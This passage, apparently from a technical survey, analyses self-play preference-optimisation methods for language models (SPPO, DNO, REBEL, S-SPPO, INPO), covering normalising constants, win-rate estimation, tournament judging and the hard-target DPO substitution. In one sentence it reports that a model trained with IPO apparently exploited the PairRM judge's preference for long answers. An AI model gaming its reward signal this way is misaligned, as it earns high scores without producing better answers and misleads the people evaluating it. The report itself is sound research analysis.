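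The squared loss makes it possible to say exactly how. Let e be the error, log Z_t − 1/(2η). Expanding the square and averaging over responses from π_t gives

SPPO's practical loss = exact loss + 2e·KL(π_t‖π) + a term that does not depend on π.

Because e is never negative, using the wrong constant always pulls the new policy towards the old one. This KL divergence is an average over the old policy's responses, so it grows without limit as the new policy's probability of any one of those responses approaches zero.

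Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, prove a general version. If an update has a KL penalty and uses another policy's samples without reweighting them, the best policy can be a fixed point only if the baseline at that policy equals the soft value. GVPO's group average, which includes the log-ratios as well as the rewards, meets this condition. Lowering the baseline by a constant adds the gradient of ordinary supervised training on the sampled responses.

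Cao and colleagues see this as a potential benefit because, with the lower baseline, their guarantee needs data that cover only the comparison policy, rather than every policy the network could represent. However, their proof uses a shift that shrinks like 1/√n as the number of prompts n grows, while SPPO's shift, η·log Z_t − 1/2, does not shrink with more data. In the example, SPPO's shift is 0.009 at 1/η = 2 and 0.079 at 1/η = 1,000.

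### Training towards targets it never reaches

The loss has a minimiser even when no distribution can match the targets, and *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* identifies it. The paper analyses regression with the mean reward in place of η·log Z. Since the mean win rate is 1/2, the results apply to SPPO with exact win rates. The minimiser maximises the win rate against π_t minus two penalties, the usual η·KL(π‖π_t) and a multiple of the χ² divergence. The χ² divergence is the average under π_t of (π(y)/π_t(y) − 1)², and it penalises large increases in probability much more heavily than KL does.

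For the worked example at 1/η = 2, the minimiser gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.575, 0.224 and 0.201, almost the same as the exact update's 0.577, 0.223 and 0.201. At 1/η = 1,000 it gives 0.946, practically zero and 0.054, whereas the exact update puts all the probability on A. C's probability falls from 0.2 to 0.054 even though its target is a huge increase, because A's target is larger and the probabilities must sum to one. The χ² penalty has a weight of about 0.021 here, 21 times the weight on the KL penalty.

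In practice, SPPO stops long before this minimum. Each round of the experiments kept the model after one pass over about 20,000 prompts, while the learning rate was still rising towards a peak of 5×10^(−7). A response that wins 60% of its comparisons has a target log-ratio of 100, and such a short run is very unlikely to get near it. The log-ratio term is therefore negligible, as in REBEL's first round on Llama-3, and the gradient for each response is proportional to w_t(y) − 1/2. The factor 1/η multiplies every gradient equally, so the adaptive optimisers normally used for language models largely cancel it.

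So at 1/η = 1,000, SPPO is close to a plain policy gradient on slightly old samples. The learning rate and early stopping provide the damping that η provides in the theory.

This also explains how 1/2 can work well even where it is a poor estimate of the soft value. When training stops early, the sign of a target matters more than its size. Training on the best and worst of five responses with a baseline of 1/2 normally raises the probability of the best and lowers that of the worst. With the exact constant at 1/η = 1,000, only A would have a positive target, and it would be tiny compared with the negative targets of B and C. With the strict-ranking constant, all three targets would be negative (−413, −633 and −483). A short training run towards such targets would mostly make the sampled responses less likely, and some of the probability they lost would go to texts that the oracle has never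 judged.

Stopping early is also a safeguard. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) considers a policy gradient with rewards of +1 and −1, old samples and no log-ratio term. Its objective grows without limit as the probability of any one badly rated response approaches zero. SPPO's squared loss sets a limit, but at 1/η = 1,000 a response that always loses reaches it only at a log-ratio of −500, which is too far away to provide any protection.

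The convergence theorem in the SPPO paper does not cover this regime. It shows that an even mixture of the T policies has a duality gap of order 1/√T, but it assumes that the loss uses the exact log Z_t, that the network reaches its target every round and that 1/η shrinks like 1/√T. At 1/η = 1,000, the basic bound for repeated damped steps is uninformative, because its upper limit on a win rate is more than 125, and a win rate cannot exceed 1. Using the exact constant would not fix the problem here either, because one exact step moves all the probability to A, and C beats A 70% of the time. Wu and colleagues list the fixed constant as a limitation, noting that it helps to reduce variance only when it is close to the soft value.

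### Estimating the constant from samples

Wu and colleagues also describe a version of SPPO that draws K responses to estimate win rates and B more to estimate Z_t. This version requires about K·B oracle queries per prompt, and they did not use it in their experiments.

When η is small, log Z is hard to estimate because rare, good responses dominate the average. Suppose the model solves a mathematics problem 1% of the time, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and η = 0.05. The true log Z is about 15.4, but a group of 16 responses has an 85% chance of containing no correct answer, in which case the estimate is 0. The mean reward divided by η is much easier to estimate. Its true value is 0.2, so a group with no correct answers underestimates it by only 0.2.

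*Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, Du et al., 2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, took this route. It replaced the sampled estimate of log Z with the mean reward of the sampled responses, which η·log Z approaches as η grows. In the preference game, this mean is the same as SPPO's constant. If K responses play one another, and each also ties with itself, every win for one is a loss for another, so their estimated win rates average exactly 1/2. SPPO therefore doesn't need to estimate the mean, although this exact balance no longer holds once training keeps only two of the five responses.

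*Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* compared the two choices on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on competition mathematics, with 16 responses per prompt. Training with the mean reward was stable, whereas training with the sampled log Z was highly unstable and sometimes collapsed, even with a much larger coefficient.

The best mean-reward runs averaged 19.6% on the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests, while GRPO scored 13.8% with equally old samples. A policy gradient with fresh samples scored 18.5% but took more than four times as long per token. The experiment supports the shortcut, but its rewards recorded whether an answer was correct, so it didn't test the shortcut on win rates.

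Because its reward is fixed, A*-PO can estimate the normalising constant more carefully before training. The logarithm of a sample average is biased low, but Brantley and colleagues show that the bias shrinks quickly with more samples if the reference model has some minimum chance of solving each problem.

They varied the number of samples from 1 to 32 with a 3-billion-parameter model, and accuracy levelled off at about eight. As the coefficient in the estimate approaches zero, the estimate approaches 1 if any sample is correct and 0 otherwise. As the coefficient grows, the estimate approaches the average reward. Results improved as they lowered the coefficient towards 1/8, but they suggest that still lower values could set a target too optimistic for the model to reach.

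The samples were also used to filter out problems that the reference model failed eight times out of eight, which cut training time by 28% and slightly raised accuracy.

### Making it a finite sum

The normalising constant is easy to compute when the policy has only a few responses to choose from. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, use this to play the game without training the model. For each prompt, the base model writes N responses and a preference model compares every pair. Their algorithm, Nash Mirror Descent, starts with equal probabilities on the N candidates and applies the exponential update repeatedly, normalising with a sum of N terms. Each round takes two linked steps using the same win rates, which speeds up convergence. The algorithm then samples the final answer from the average of all the rounds' policies. A second algorithm, Best-of-Nash,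 finds the equilibrium among the candidates directly by linear programming.

In the first round, the normalising sum is the same sample average that makes log Z unreliable as a regression target. It causes no trouble here because the policy assigns probability only to the candidates. There is still sampling error, because the N candidates may not represent the full game.

With 64 candidates from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, Nash Mirror Descent raised the win rate against reference answers from 62.9% to 73.1% on Reddit summaries. On two sets of general instructions, it raised the win rate from 44.1% to 67.8% (HelpSteer2) and from 23.9% to 46.7% (UltraFeedback). A language model judged the answers to 100 prompts from each dataset. Best-of-Nash did better on all three by at most 2.1 points, which is too little to separate the methods on so few prompts. On the summaries, both methods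 came close to a version of the model trained with DPO.

Hosseini and colleagues also prove that the duality gap is at most 5·ε·C, where ε measures the preference model's error and C is the reciprocal of the base model's probability for its least likely response. They show that no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case. For text, though, C is at least the number of possible responses, as in REBEL's guarantee for the game, and the theorem requires N to be even larger. The theorem therefore cannot explain why 64 candidates were enough.

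The method also moves computation from training to inference, since every prompt needs 64 responses and 2,016 comparisons. It only chooses among responses the base model has written, so it will usually miss a good answer that the model almost never produces.

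## Estimating win probabilities from a few sampled responses

Both ways of dealing with log Z_t leave the expected win rate w_t(y) in the target, so a handful of samples has to stand in for the whole policy. From its K responses y_1, …, y_K to a prompt, SPPO estimates the win rate of each as

ŵ(y_i) = (1/K)·Σ_k P(y_i ≻ y_k).

The same K samples serve as candidates and as opponents. This reduces the number of responses to generate, but every response must be compared with every other. Each comparison counts for both responses, so comparing all pairs takes K(K − 1)/2 queries, which is 10 for five responses, 28 for eight and 120 for sixteen. With five responses to each of about 20,000 prompts, one round of SPPO needs roughly 200,000 comparisons. This was practical for Wu and colleagues because their oracle, PairRM, is a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters.

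### Verdicts and probabilities

A person, or a language model prompted to choose, normally just picks one of the two responses. PairRM instead outputs a number s for each pair, and σ(s) is its estimate of the probability that the first response wins. The numbers for different pairs don't have to be consistent with one another, so PairRM can represent preference cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

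The difference matters a lot when K is small. Suppose a response is compared with five opponents drawn independently from the current policy. With yes/no verdicts, the standard error of its estimated win rate is √(w(1 − w)/5). When w is near one half, this is about 0.22, as large as the true gap between A and B in the worked example. The table gives the standard errors for all three responses.

| Response | True win rate | Standard error, five verdicts | Standard error, five probabilities |
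|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

When the oracle answers yes or no, the estimated win probability varies with both the opponents sampled from the policy and the randomness in the oracle's answers. Using exact probabilities instead removes the second source, which accounts for about four fifths of the variance for A and two thirds for B. With five yes-or-no answers each, B's estimate is higher than A's about 15% of the time and equal to it another 19%.

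Scoring two responses against the same opponents also often helps. If preferences follow a ranking, a strong opponent lowers both estimates, and much of that error cancels when they are subtracted. In the worked example, sharing opponents has almost no effect, because C is hard for A to beat but easy for B.

### Which errors matter

Noise is least harmful in the target of a squared loss, because only the target's mean affects the minimiser. *REBEL* relies on this when it replaces win rates with single verdicts. For A and B, the difference between two such verdicts is −1, 0 or 1, with a mean of 0.22 and a standard deviation of about 0.69.

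Finding the minimiser still takes more data when the estimates are noisy. Language model training rarely samples the same pair of responses twice, so the noise has to average out across similar prompts and responses. A network trained for many passes over one batch can fit the noise instead.

DNO loses this protection because its target, σ(w_t(y) − w_t(y')), passes the win-rate difference through a sigmoid. Its cross-entropy loss is also smallest when the prediction equals the mean target, but the mean of σ(noisy difference) is not σ(mean difference). With one independent verdict for each response, the mean target for A and B corresponds to a win-rate difference of 0.204 instead of 0.22. With five verdicts each, it corresponds to about 0.215.

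That bias is small because the sigmoid is nearly straight around zero, but it grows if the differences are large. Multiplying the win rates and η by the same constant leaves the ideal policy unchanged, and Rosset and colleagues use this rescaling to justify DNO's practical version. With a constant of 10, single verdicts would shrink the apparent difference between A and B from 0.22 to 0.045. Rosset and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect an accurate value for this target, and the practical version does without it.

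SPPO's estimator has a bias of its own, because the sum includes the comparison of y_i with itself, which always contributes one half. On average the estimate is

1/2 + (1 − 1/K)·(w_t(y) − 1/2).

At K = 5, A's expected estimate is 0.564 instead of 0.58, and B's is 0.388 instead of 0.36. The expected estimates all move towards one half by the same factor, so the effect on SPPO's loss is the same as lowering 1/η from 1,000 to 800. This hardly matters when training stops long before it reaches the targets.

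DNO's estimator leaves out the self-comparison but adds an answer from a stronger teacher, GPT-4-Turbo, to the opponents. With five samples from the policy, each is compared with the other four and with the teacher's answer. If the teacher beats all five, this again shrinks the estimates uniformly. Otherwise the estimate favours responses that beat the teacher, whether or not they do well against the policy.

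Selecting training responses by their estimated win rates causes a larger error. Suppose five responses are equally good and the oracle decides every comparison with a coin flip. Each has a true win rate of one half, but the luckiest wins 3.3 of its four comparisons on average, so SPPO's formula would give it an average estimated win rate of 0.76. The unluckiest would get 0.24. The argument that noise is harmless does not apply here, because noise affects which responses enter the training set.

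For equally good responses the error cancels over many prompts, since each is as likely to finish last as first. A response that is somewhat better than average will be selected more often as the best than as the worst, so its average target will be too high. Estimating the win rates of the selected responses against a fresh set of samples would remove this bias, at the price of more generation and more queries. PairRM's probabilities contain no coin flips, which reduces the problem, but any mistakes in its scores still influence the selection. (What training on the best and worst response does to the policy is a separate matter, taken up later.)

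### How many samples SPPO needs

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of K. In both versions of the experiment, they trained on the best and worst of five responses, changing only the estimated win rates used as targets. The estimate averaged over all five samples with K = 5 but only the two selected responses with K = 2, which made the winner's estimate (1/2 + P(y_w ≻ y_l))/2. The table shows AlpacaEval 2.0 results for Mistral-7B-Instruct, in per cent.

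| Round | Length-controlled, K = 2 | Length-controlled, K = 5 | Raw, K = 2 | Raw, K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.85 | 24.79 | 23.53 | 23.51 |
| 2 | 26.91 | 26.89 | 27.24 | 27.62 |
| 3 | 28.26 | 28.53 | 28.22 | 31.02 |

The final length-controlled rates differ by 0.27 points, too little to be meaningful on 805 prompts. The raw rates differ by 2.8 points, but the K = 5 model wrote longer answers, averaging 2,163 characters against 1,961. Wu and colleagues conclude that SPPO is robust to noise in the estimated win rate.

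The experiment is a fairly weak test of that. At 1/η = 1,000 and with such short training, the sign of each target matters more than its size, and both estimates normally put the winner above one half and the loser below it. The experiment also doesn't show that two responses are enough, because the K = 2 version still compared all five responses to choose its pair. A version that sampled only two would need one comparison per prompt instead of ten, but would usually train on a less extreme pair.

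Zhang and colleagues developed INPO partly to avoid estimating win rates, which they argue takes substantial resources and may introduce errors that hurt performance. Estimation does require more resources than INPO's loss, which, like online IPO's, needs only one preference judgment per pair. But the ablation gives little sign that sampling error in the targets limited SPPO's performance. It did not test the effect of errors in PairRM, which both versions used.

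### Cheaper ways to rank responses

Rosset and colleagues showed GPT-4-Turbo all six responses to a prompt at once (five from the policy and one from the teacher) and asked it to score each out of 6. The rubric adds points for qualities such as relevance, completeness, correctness and concision. One query replaces 15 pairwise comparisons, and the judge reads each response once instead of five times. Annotation was still the largest expense. In their biggest experiment, each round of about 100,000 prompts cost about $34,000 for annotation and $6,000 for generating the responses, and training cost less than either.

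This shortcut loses some of what the game was meant to capture. Six scores always rank the six answers, possibly with ties, so they cannot represent a cycle of preferences among them. A two-point lead in score is also not a win probability. Showing the candidates together does make the scores partly relative. The teacher's average score fell from 4.99 to 4.59 over three rounds as the policy improved, even though the teacher's answers had been fixed in advance. Rosset and colleagues could not tell whether this was harmless.

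Scores also become less informative as the answers become more alike. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents for open-ended tasks such as planning trips. When a language model repeatedly scored the same answers one at a time, its scores varied about as much between repetitions as between answers.

*Tournament-GRPO* (2026) compared separate scores, pairwise comparisons and tournaments on long-form writing, with eight responses per prompt. Training on separate scores scored 38.98 overall, and training on all 28 pairwise comparisons scored 46.25. Tournaments scored about 6 points higher than pairwise comparisons with only 21 judge calls, and cut training time from 88.6 to 67.8 hours. The gap between separate scores and pairwise comparisons supports using relative judgements. The further gain from tournaments is harder to interpret, because fewer comparisons should not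 give a better estimate of the same win rate.

INPO's experiments used a simpler tournament to find the best and worst of eight responses. The responses first play four matches. The four winners then play each other to find an overall winner, and the four losers play each other to find an overall loser. These two meet in a final match, and the pair enters the training set only if the overall winner wins again. The tournament takes 11 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 28, and the number grows in proportion to the number of responses K rather than K². It produces a pair but no win rates, so it suits a loss that needs only verdicts.

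A knockout's result also depends on the draw. In the worked example, B has the lowest expected win rate of the three, but if A and C play first and B meets the winner, B wins the tournament 59% of the time, because C usually eliminates A and B usually beats C. If A gets the bye instead, A wins 78% of the time. A knockout is least reliable as a substitute for win rates when preferences are cyclic, which is the case that motivates the game.

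Even without cycles, a random draw can make two good responses meet early. *ArenaRL* reduces this risk by seeding. The policy first writes one response by always choosing its most probable token, and the judge compares every other response with it. These comparisons determine the seeds for a knockout in which the strongest seed starts against the weakest. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report almost the same accuracy as a full round robin, with a number of comparisons proportional to the number of responses. They also query the judge twice per match, swapping the order of the responses, because language models tend to favour one position. This doubles the number of judge calls.

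*Reasoning Arena* (2026) compares each new response with only the best, median and worst responses so far. It can make these comparisons as soon as the new response is finished, whereas a round robin has to wait for the slowest one. But the three opponents are not a random sample of the policy's responses, so the results are adequate for ranking but not for estimating w_t. If the judge follows a strict ranking, for example, every response between the median and the best wins two of its three matches, whatever its exact position.

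### Confident verdicts on near-identical responses

More samples reduce the error from using a small set of opponents, but they don't correct the oracle's mistakes. There was a sign of such mistakes in the baselines Wu and colleagues tested. PairRM preferred the final model trained with the IPO loss to the final SPPO model, while AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge strongly favoured SPPO. Wu and colleagues suspect the IPO model had exploited PairRM's preference for long answers.

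*S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines a different error, in which an oracle strongly prefers one of two responses that mean the same thing, when it should give each about an even chance of winning. The paper measures the similarity S of SPPO's winning and losing responses as the cosine between their embeddings (vectors that a separate small model computes from the text), with negative values set to zero. Even for pairs with S above 0.9, PairRM often gave win rates far from one half. SPPO uses these win rates as exact targets, so it trains the model to favor one response over another that means nearly the same thing.

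Their correction pulls both win rates towards one half in proportion to the similarity:

ŵ_c(y) = 1/2 + (1 − S)·(ŵ(y) − 1/2).

A response with an estimated win rate of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.95 to its rival gets a corrected win rate of 0.52. At 1/η = 1,000, this lowers its target log-ratio from 400 to 20. A short training run won't reach either target, but in practice the correction still weights the training data by reducing that pair's influence relative to pairs whose responses really differ.

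S-SPPO also penalizes the cosine between the model's internal representations of the two responses. Chen and colleagues worry that weaker targets could let these representations merge, and the penalty pushes them apart. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, as judged by GPT-4-Turbo, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each part switched on or off.

| Corrected win rates | Representation penalty | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
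|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 35.69 | 42.24 | 44.79 |
| Yes | No | 38.39 | 43.91 | 46.16 |
| No | Yes | 37.01 | 43.79 | 45.20 |
| Yes | Yes | 38.18 | 44.77 | 47.46 |

By the third round, the correction alone adds 1.4 points, the penalty alone adds 0.4, and the two together add 2.7. These differences are modest for 805 prompts. Some of the gap may also reflect other differences in training, because the first row comes from the models that Wu and colleagues released, not from a new run on the same set-up. On Arena-Hard, SPPO's score fell from 31.0 to 29.8 over three rounds, while S-SPPO's rose from 30.0 to 31.5.

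Three different embedding models gave final results between 46.9% and 47.7%, so the choice of model matters little. The correction adds only about five seconds to a round of roughly 66 minutes, 49 of which are spent generating and comparing the responses. None of the ablations replaces S with another weighting, such as one based on length or on PairRM's own uncertainty, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on measuring meaning.

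Responses with similar wording can differ in quality. For example, a missing minus sign can ruin a proof but barely change its embedding. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claims to general language tasks, but point out that the correction can only weaken a training signal, not reverse it. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, S-SPPO scored 78.9% and SPPO 78.2%, so the correction did no visible harm to accuracy there.

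They also prove that the corrected preferences still define a valid game. Similarity is symmetric, so the two corrected win probabilities for a pair add up to one, and the usual convergence result still holds. But the corrected game can have a different Nash policy. If A and B in the worked example had a similarity of 0.5 and C resembled neither, P(A ≻ B) would fall from 0.9 to 0.7, and C's equilibrium share would fall from four ninths to two sevenths. This change improves the equilibrium if the oracle's 0.9 was too high, but distorts it if 0.9 was accurate.

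The proof also applies the correction to each comparison before averaging. The training procedure averages first and then scales the result by the similarity of the one selected pair, so its targets are not exactly the win rates of the corrected game.

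## Direct Nash Optimization and its DPO-like version

REBEL and SPPO put win rates directly into a squared loss. DNO starts from the same pairwise equation as REBEL, in which the normalising constant has cancelled, but fits it with cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions. In the version that Rosset and colleagues trained, the loss depends only on which of two responses ranks higher, not on the win rates themselves.

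### A sigmoid on both sides

For two responses y and y', let d be the difference between their log-ratios:

d = log[π(y)/π_t(y)] − log[π(y')/π_t(y')].

Under the target update, η·d equals w_t(y) − w_t(y'). DNO passes both quantities through the sigmoid, which gives a prediction q and a target p:

q = σ(η·d), p = σ(w_t(y) − w_t(y')).

The loss for the pair is the cross-entropy between them:

−p·log q − (1 − p)·log(1 − q).

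Rosset and colleagues derive this from what they call the policy's *internal reward*, η·log[π(y)/π_t(y)] + η·log Z_t. This is the reward for which π would be the exact target update of π_t. Training adjusts the policy until its internal reward matches the win rate, and log Z_t cancels as before.

The target p differs from the oracle's preference probability. In the worked example, the oracle prefers A to B with probability 0.9, while p for that pair is σ(0.58 − 0.36), or 0.555. p can even be below 0.5 when the oracle's probability is above it. C beats A in 70% of direct comparisons, but A does better against the policy as a whole, so p for C against A is σ(0.51 − 0.58), or 0.483, and the loss lowers C relative to A.

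For a fixed p, cross-entropy is smallest only when q = p. Because the sigmoid is strictly increasing, this happens only when η·d equals the win-rate difference. If the network can represent the target update, that policy therefore has the lowest possible loss on every pair. If the pairs also cover all the responses, it is the only minimiser, for the same reason as in REBEL. For A and B, the minimum is at d = 0.44, as in the exact update.

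With exact win rates and a flexible enough network, the sigmoid doesn't change where training should end, only how strongly each pair affects the updates along the way. Near the minimum, the excess loss is about one eighth of REBEL's squared error for responses with similar win rates, and about one tenth when the win rates differ by 1. Far from the minimum, the two losses differ more, because the gradient of a squared error grows with the error, whereas DNO's gradient with respect to d is η·(q − p), which never exceeds η in size. A badly misfitted pair therefore dominates a batch less than it would in REBEL.

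An appendix to the DNO paper adapts the loss to the game with a penalty for leaving the reference model. The adapted loss measures the log-ratios relative to Nash-MD's mixture of the current policy and the reference model, instead of π_t. The mixture's normalising constant cancels along with Z_t, so it does not have to be computed. Sampling is harder, because the version that is meant to converge in its latest policy needs responses from the mixture. Rosset and colleagues suggest using Nash-MD's token-by-token approximation for this. Their experiments use the game without the penalty.

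### The practical algorithm

The practical version is called DNO-Prct. It begins with π_1 set to the reference model, whereas the theoretical algorithm begins with a uniform distribution over all texts. Each round then has five steps:

1. Draw a set of prompts and obtain an answer to each from a stronger model, the *teacher*.
2. Sample K responses to each prompt from the current policy π_t.
3. Rank the K + 1 responses to each prompt by their win rates against one another.
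4. Form pairs of a winner y_w and a loser y_l, keeping only those with a large margin between the two.
5. Starting from π_t, minimise the DPO loss with π_t as the reference:

−log σ( η̃·log[π(y_w)/π_t(y_w)] − η̃·log[π(y_l)/π_t(y_l)] ).

The result is π_{t+1}. After the last round, the practical algorithm returns the policy that did best on validation data. The theoretical algorithm returns an even mixture of all the policies, which Rosset and colleagues consider unrealistic to deploy.

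Step 1 can include the teacher's answer because the loss can be computed on responses from any source. But the exact update would make little direct use of that answer. At η = 0.5, the target update multiplies a response's probability by at most about 2.7, so a long text that the model almost never writes would stay almost as rare. The DPO loss does not limit how much the probability can grow.

For step 2, Rosset and colleagues find that the fewest samples are needed when the responses come from a source close to the target update. Rejection sampling from π_t could imitate such a source, but they estimate that the extra work of generating rejected responses would about cancel out the benefit of the better samples. They therefore sample directly from π_t, with K = 5.

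The experiments used GPT-4-Turbo's scores out of 6 in place of the win rates in step 3 and to define the margin in step 4. A winner had to score 5 or 6, and the loser had to score at least 2 points lower, or at least 1 point lower if the winner was one of the model's own responses. The margin was smaller in that case because the teacher's answers rarely scored below 5, so the model could seldom beat them by 2 points. Every pair that met these conditions was eligible for training. A simple detector marked highly repetitive responses as losers.

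Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, re-implemented the algorithm from its published description and wrote pseudo-code for the pair construction. They apply the exception more narrowly, only when the model's own response beats the teacher's. If the teacher's answer scores 6 and the model's five responses score 5, 4, 3, 3 and 1, the original rule gives eight pairs, since the 6 and the 5 each beat the other four. The narrower rule gives seven, because the 5 no longer counts as beating the 4.

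Each round's training set also includes old pairs, up to 30% of those from the previous round, 15% from the round before, and so on. These are meant to keep the new policy from returning to behaviors that earlier rounds had trained away. However, the old pairs keep their original ranking, which in a game can become outdated as the policy changes. In the worked example, A outranks C at first, but after two target updates A has become so common that C outranks it. An old pair with A as the winner would then push the policy in the wrong direction.

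### From a soft target to a target of 1

The loss in step 5 is DNO's loss with p set to 1, which removes the second term and turns the first into the DPO loss. This substitution is where the practical algorithm departs from the derivation, and on its face it is a poor approximation. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so their difference is at most 1 and p is at most σ(1), or 0.731. Reaching that maximum requires one response that always wins and another that always loses. For A against B, p is 0.555, and the substitution replaces it with 1.

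Rosset and colleagues justify it by the rescaling mentioned earlier, which multiplies the win rates and η by the same constant c and leaves the target update unchanged. The soft target, however, becomes σ(c·[w_t(y) − w_t(y')]), which approaches 1 as c grows. The coefficient in the loss becomes η̃ = c·η. (They call it a learning rate, but it is not the optimiser's learning rate, which is a separate setting.)

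Raising the target for A and B to 0.95 requires c·0.22 = log 19 ≈ 2.94, so c is about 13.4 and the loss coefficient rises from 0.5 to about 6.7. The table shows how the required scale depends on the gap in win rates.

| Pair | Win-rate gap | Soft target | Scale c for a target of 0.95 | Loss coefficient, if η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | 0.07 | 0.517 | 42 | 21 |
| C over B | 0.15 | 0.537 | 19.6 | 9.8 |
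| A over B | 0.22 | 0.555 | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Best over worst of five, strict ranking (average gap) | 0.67 | 0.661 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Always wins over always loses | 1 | 0.731 | 2.9 | 1.5 |

With a target of 1, the loss always pushes d upwards, but the push weakens as q approaches 1. Rescaling to a larger coefficient is useful because the push then becomes weak at roughly the point where d is correct. With a coefficient of 6.7, it has fallen to a tenth of its initial strength by the time d reaches 0.44, the correct value for A and B, whereas with a coefficient of 0.5 it would still have 89% of its strength there.

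It works for only one size of gap at a time, though, because all pairs share the same c. At c = 13.4, the soft target is 0.88 for C over B and only 0.72 for A over C, so treating either as 1 is still a considerable error.

A large c also makes d hard to estimate for pairs with wide gaps, because the sigmoid is nearly flat close to 1. Suppose one response always wins and the other always loses. At η = 0.5 the correct value of d is 2, but with c = 13.4 the prediction is within two millionths of 1 whether d is 2 or 3, so a correct step is barely distinguishable from one that is far too large. The error analysis of Rosset and colleagues has a worst-case factor of 1/(1 − σ(1)), about 3.7. With c = 13.4 this becomes 1/(1 − σ(c)), about 650,000.

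This is the theoretical reason for the filter in step 4. If every remaining pair has a wide gap, a moderate c brings all the targets close to 1. In the experiments, however, the filter used GPT-4-Turbo's scores, and Tsai and colleagues point out that a wide gap on a 0-to-6 scale is not a calibrated gap in win rates. The relaxed 1-point margin also admits pairs with narrow gaps, and the model trains on them with the same target of 1.

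The coefficients in the experiments do not follow the argument either. One would expect a fairly large value from it, but Rosset and colleagues used 0.1 or 0.05, chosen after a brief search, and Tsai and colleagues used 0.1. These values do not contradict the theory, because any coefficient equals c·η for some small enough η. With c = 13.4, a coefficient of 0.1 implies that η is about 0.0075. The exact update at that η would separate the log-ratios of A and B by 29, multiplying the odds of A over B by several trillion, which no round of training is meant to do. Tsai and colleagues note that their runs do not test the rescaling argument, and that a proper test would vary the coefficient while holding the margin fixed.

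### No size, and no stopping point

With a target of 1, the loss treats every pair that passes the filter the same way. In the example with scores of 6, 5, 4, 3, 3 and 1, the responses that scored 4 and 1 lose to the same two winners, and at first the loss pushes both down equally hard relative to those winners. Tsai and colleagues make this point about the first update. Since π starts equal to π_t, every d is zero and every pair has the same weight, whatever its rating gap. The original loss would start with a weight proportional to p − 1/2, which is about 13 times larger for a gap of 1 than for a gap of 0.07.

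Replacing the soft target with 1 also removes the stopping point. With a soft target of 0.555, training on A and B settles at d = 0.44. With a target of 1 it never settles, because raising d always lowers −log σ(η̃·d). Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove this for DPO when the data consist of pairs with no responses in common and the model has a separate parameter for each response. The gap between each winner's log-ratio and its loser's then grows without limit for any positive coefficient, which affects only how quickly it grows.

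The same reasoning applies to any finite set of consistent pairs. Pairs are consistent if their responses can be ranked with each winner above its loser. Widening every gap in this ranking lowers the loss on every pair, so the loss has no finite minimiser. DNO-Prct's data are normally consistent because all the new pairs for a prompt come from one set of scores, and so cannot form a cycle, and because each round uses different prompts, so old pairs do not contradict new ones.

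A real network shares its parameters across responses and may not be able to separate every pair. But Fisch and colleagues consider their case more realistic than it looks, because preference datasets usually contain only one or a few verdicts per pair, while models have billions of parameters. If the data contained many conflicting verdicts on the same pair, the minimum would be finite but would reflect the odds in direct comparisons instead of expected win rates, which leads to a different equilibrium.

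The learning rate and the number of updates therefore determine how far the policy moves in a round, much as they do in SPPO at 1/η = 1,000. At a coefficient of 0.1, the push on a pair has lost only 2% of its initial strength when d reaches 0.44, and d would have to reach 29 for the push to fall to a tenth of that strength. Rosset and colleagues trained for at most one pass over each round's new pairs to prevent overfitting, and found that later rounds needed a lower learning rate. Tsai and colleagues tried two learning rates that differed by a factor of ten and got win rates that differed by 5 to 10 points.

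### The case for the substitution

The hard target requires much less precise scores from the judge than the soft target does. The soft target needs the expected win rates of both responses, on a scale where a difference of 0.2 means the same thing for every prompt. The hard target needs only the correct order and a rough idea of which gaps are wide. A judge that is too generous, or that bunches its scores in the middle of the scale, gives the wrong numbers but still orders the responses correctly. The hard-target loss also runs on existing DPO code, and both groups used the same open-source library for it.

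For a short training run, there is a better defence than rescaling. Early in training, what matters is the direction of the update and how its strength varies between pairs. The direction is right whenever the ranking is right, because the target update also raises the response with the higher win rate relative to the other. The relative strengths are wrong, but the filter limits the error. If all the remaining gaps lay between 0.5 and 1, the original loss would give the widest gap less than twice the weight of the narrowest, so weighting them equally would be a mild distortion. This defence doesn't require a particular coefficient, and it fits runs that stop long before the sigmoid flattens. But it depends on the scores tracking win rates, and neither group measured whether they do.

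One could also keep the size of the preference. Fisch and colleagues train a policy offline by regressing differences in log-ratios onto differences in reward, which is REBEL's loss on a fixed dataset. This restores a finite target for each pair, but it requires reliable scores, and Rosset and colleagues doubted that a language-model judge could supply them. SPPO fits win rates estimated by a small preference model, so a soft-target version of DNO would be feasible with a similar model. Neither Rosset and colleagues nor Tsai and colleagues trained a model that way, so we can't tell from their experiments how much the hard target hurts performance in practice.

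### How much of the game remains

Researchers who developed competing methods regard DNO-Prct as iterated DPO. Wu and colleagues object that it uses the DPO loss instead of the loss derived in the DNO paper, and relies on GPT-4 for model answers and numerical scores. Zhang and colleagues call it an online version of DPO and attribute its use of the DPO loss to the difficulty of estimating win rates. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) lists the two losses in the same table, classing DPO as offline and DNO-Prct as online. Apart from the coefficient's symbol, the formulas differ only in the policy in the denominators, which is π_ref for DPO and π_t for DNO-Prct.

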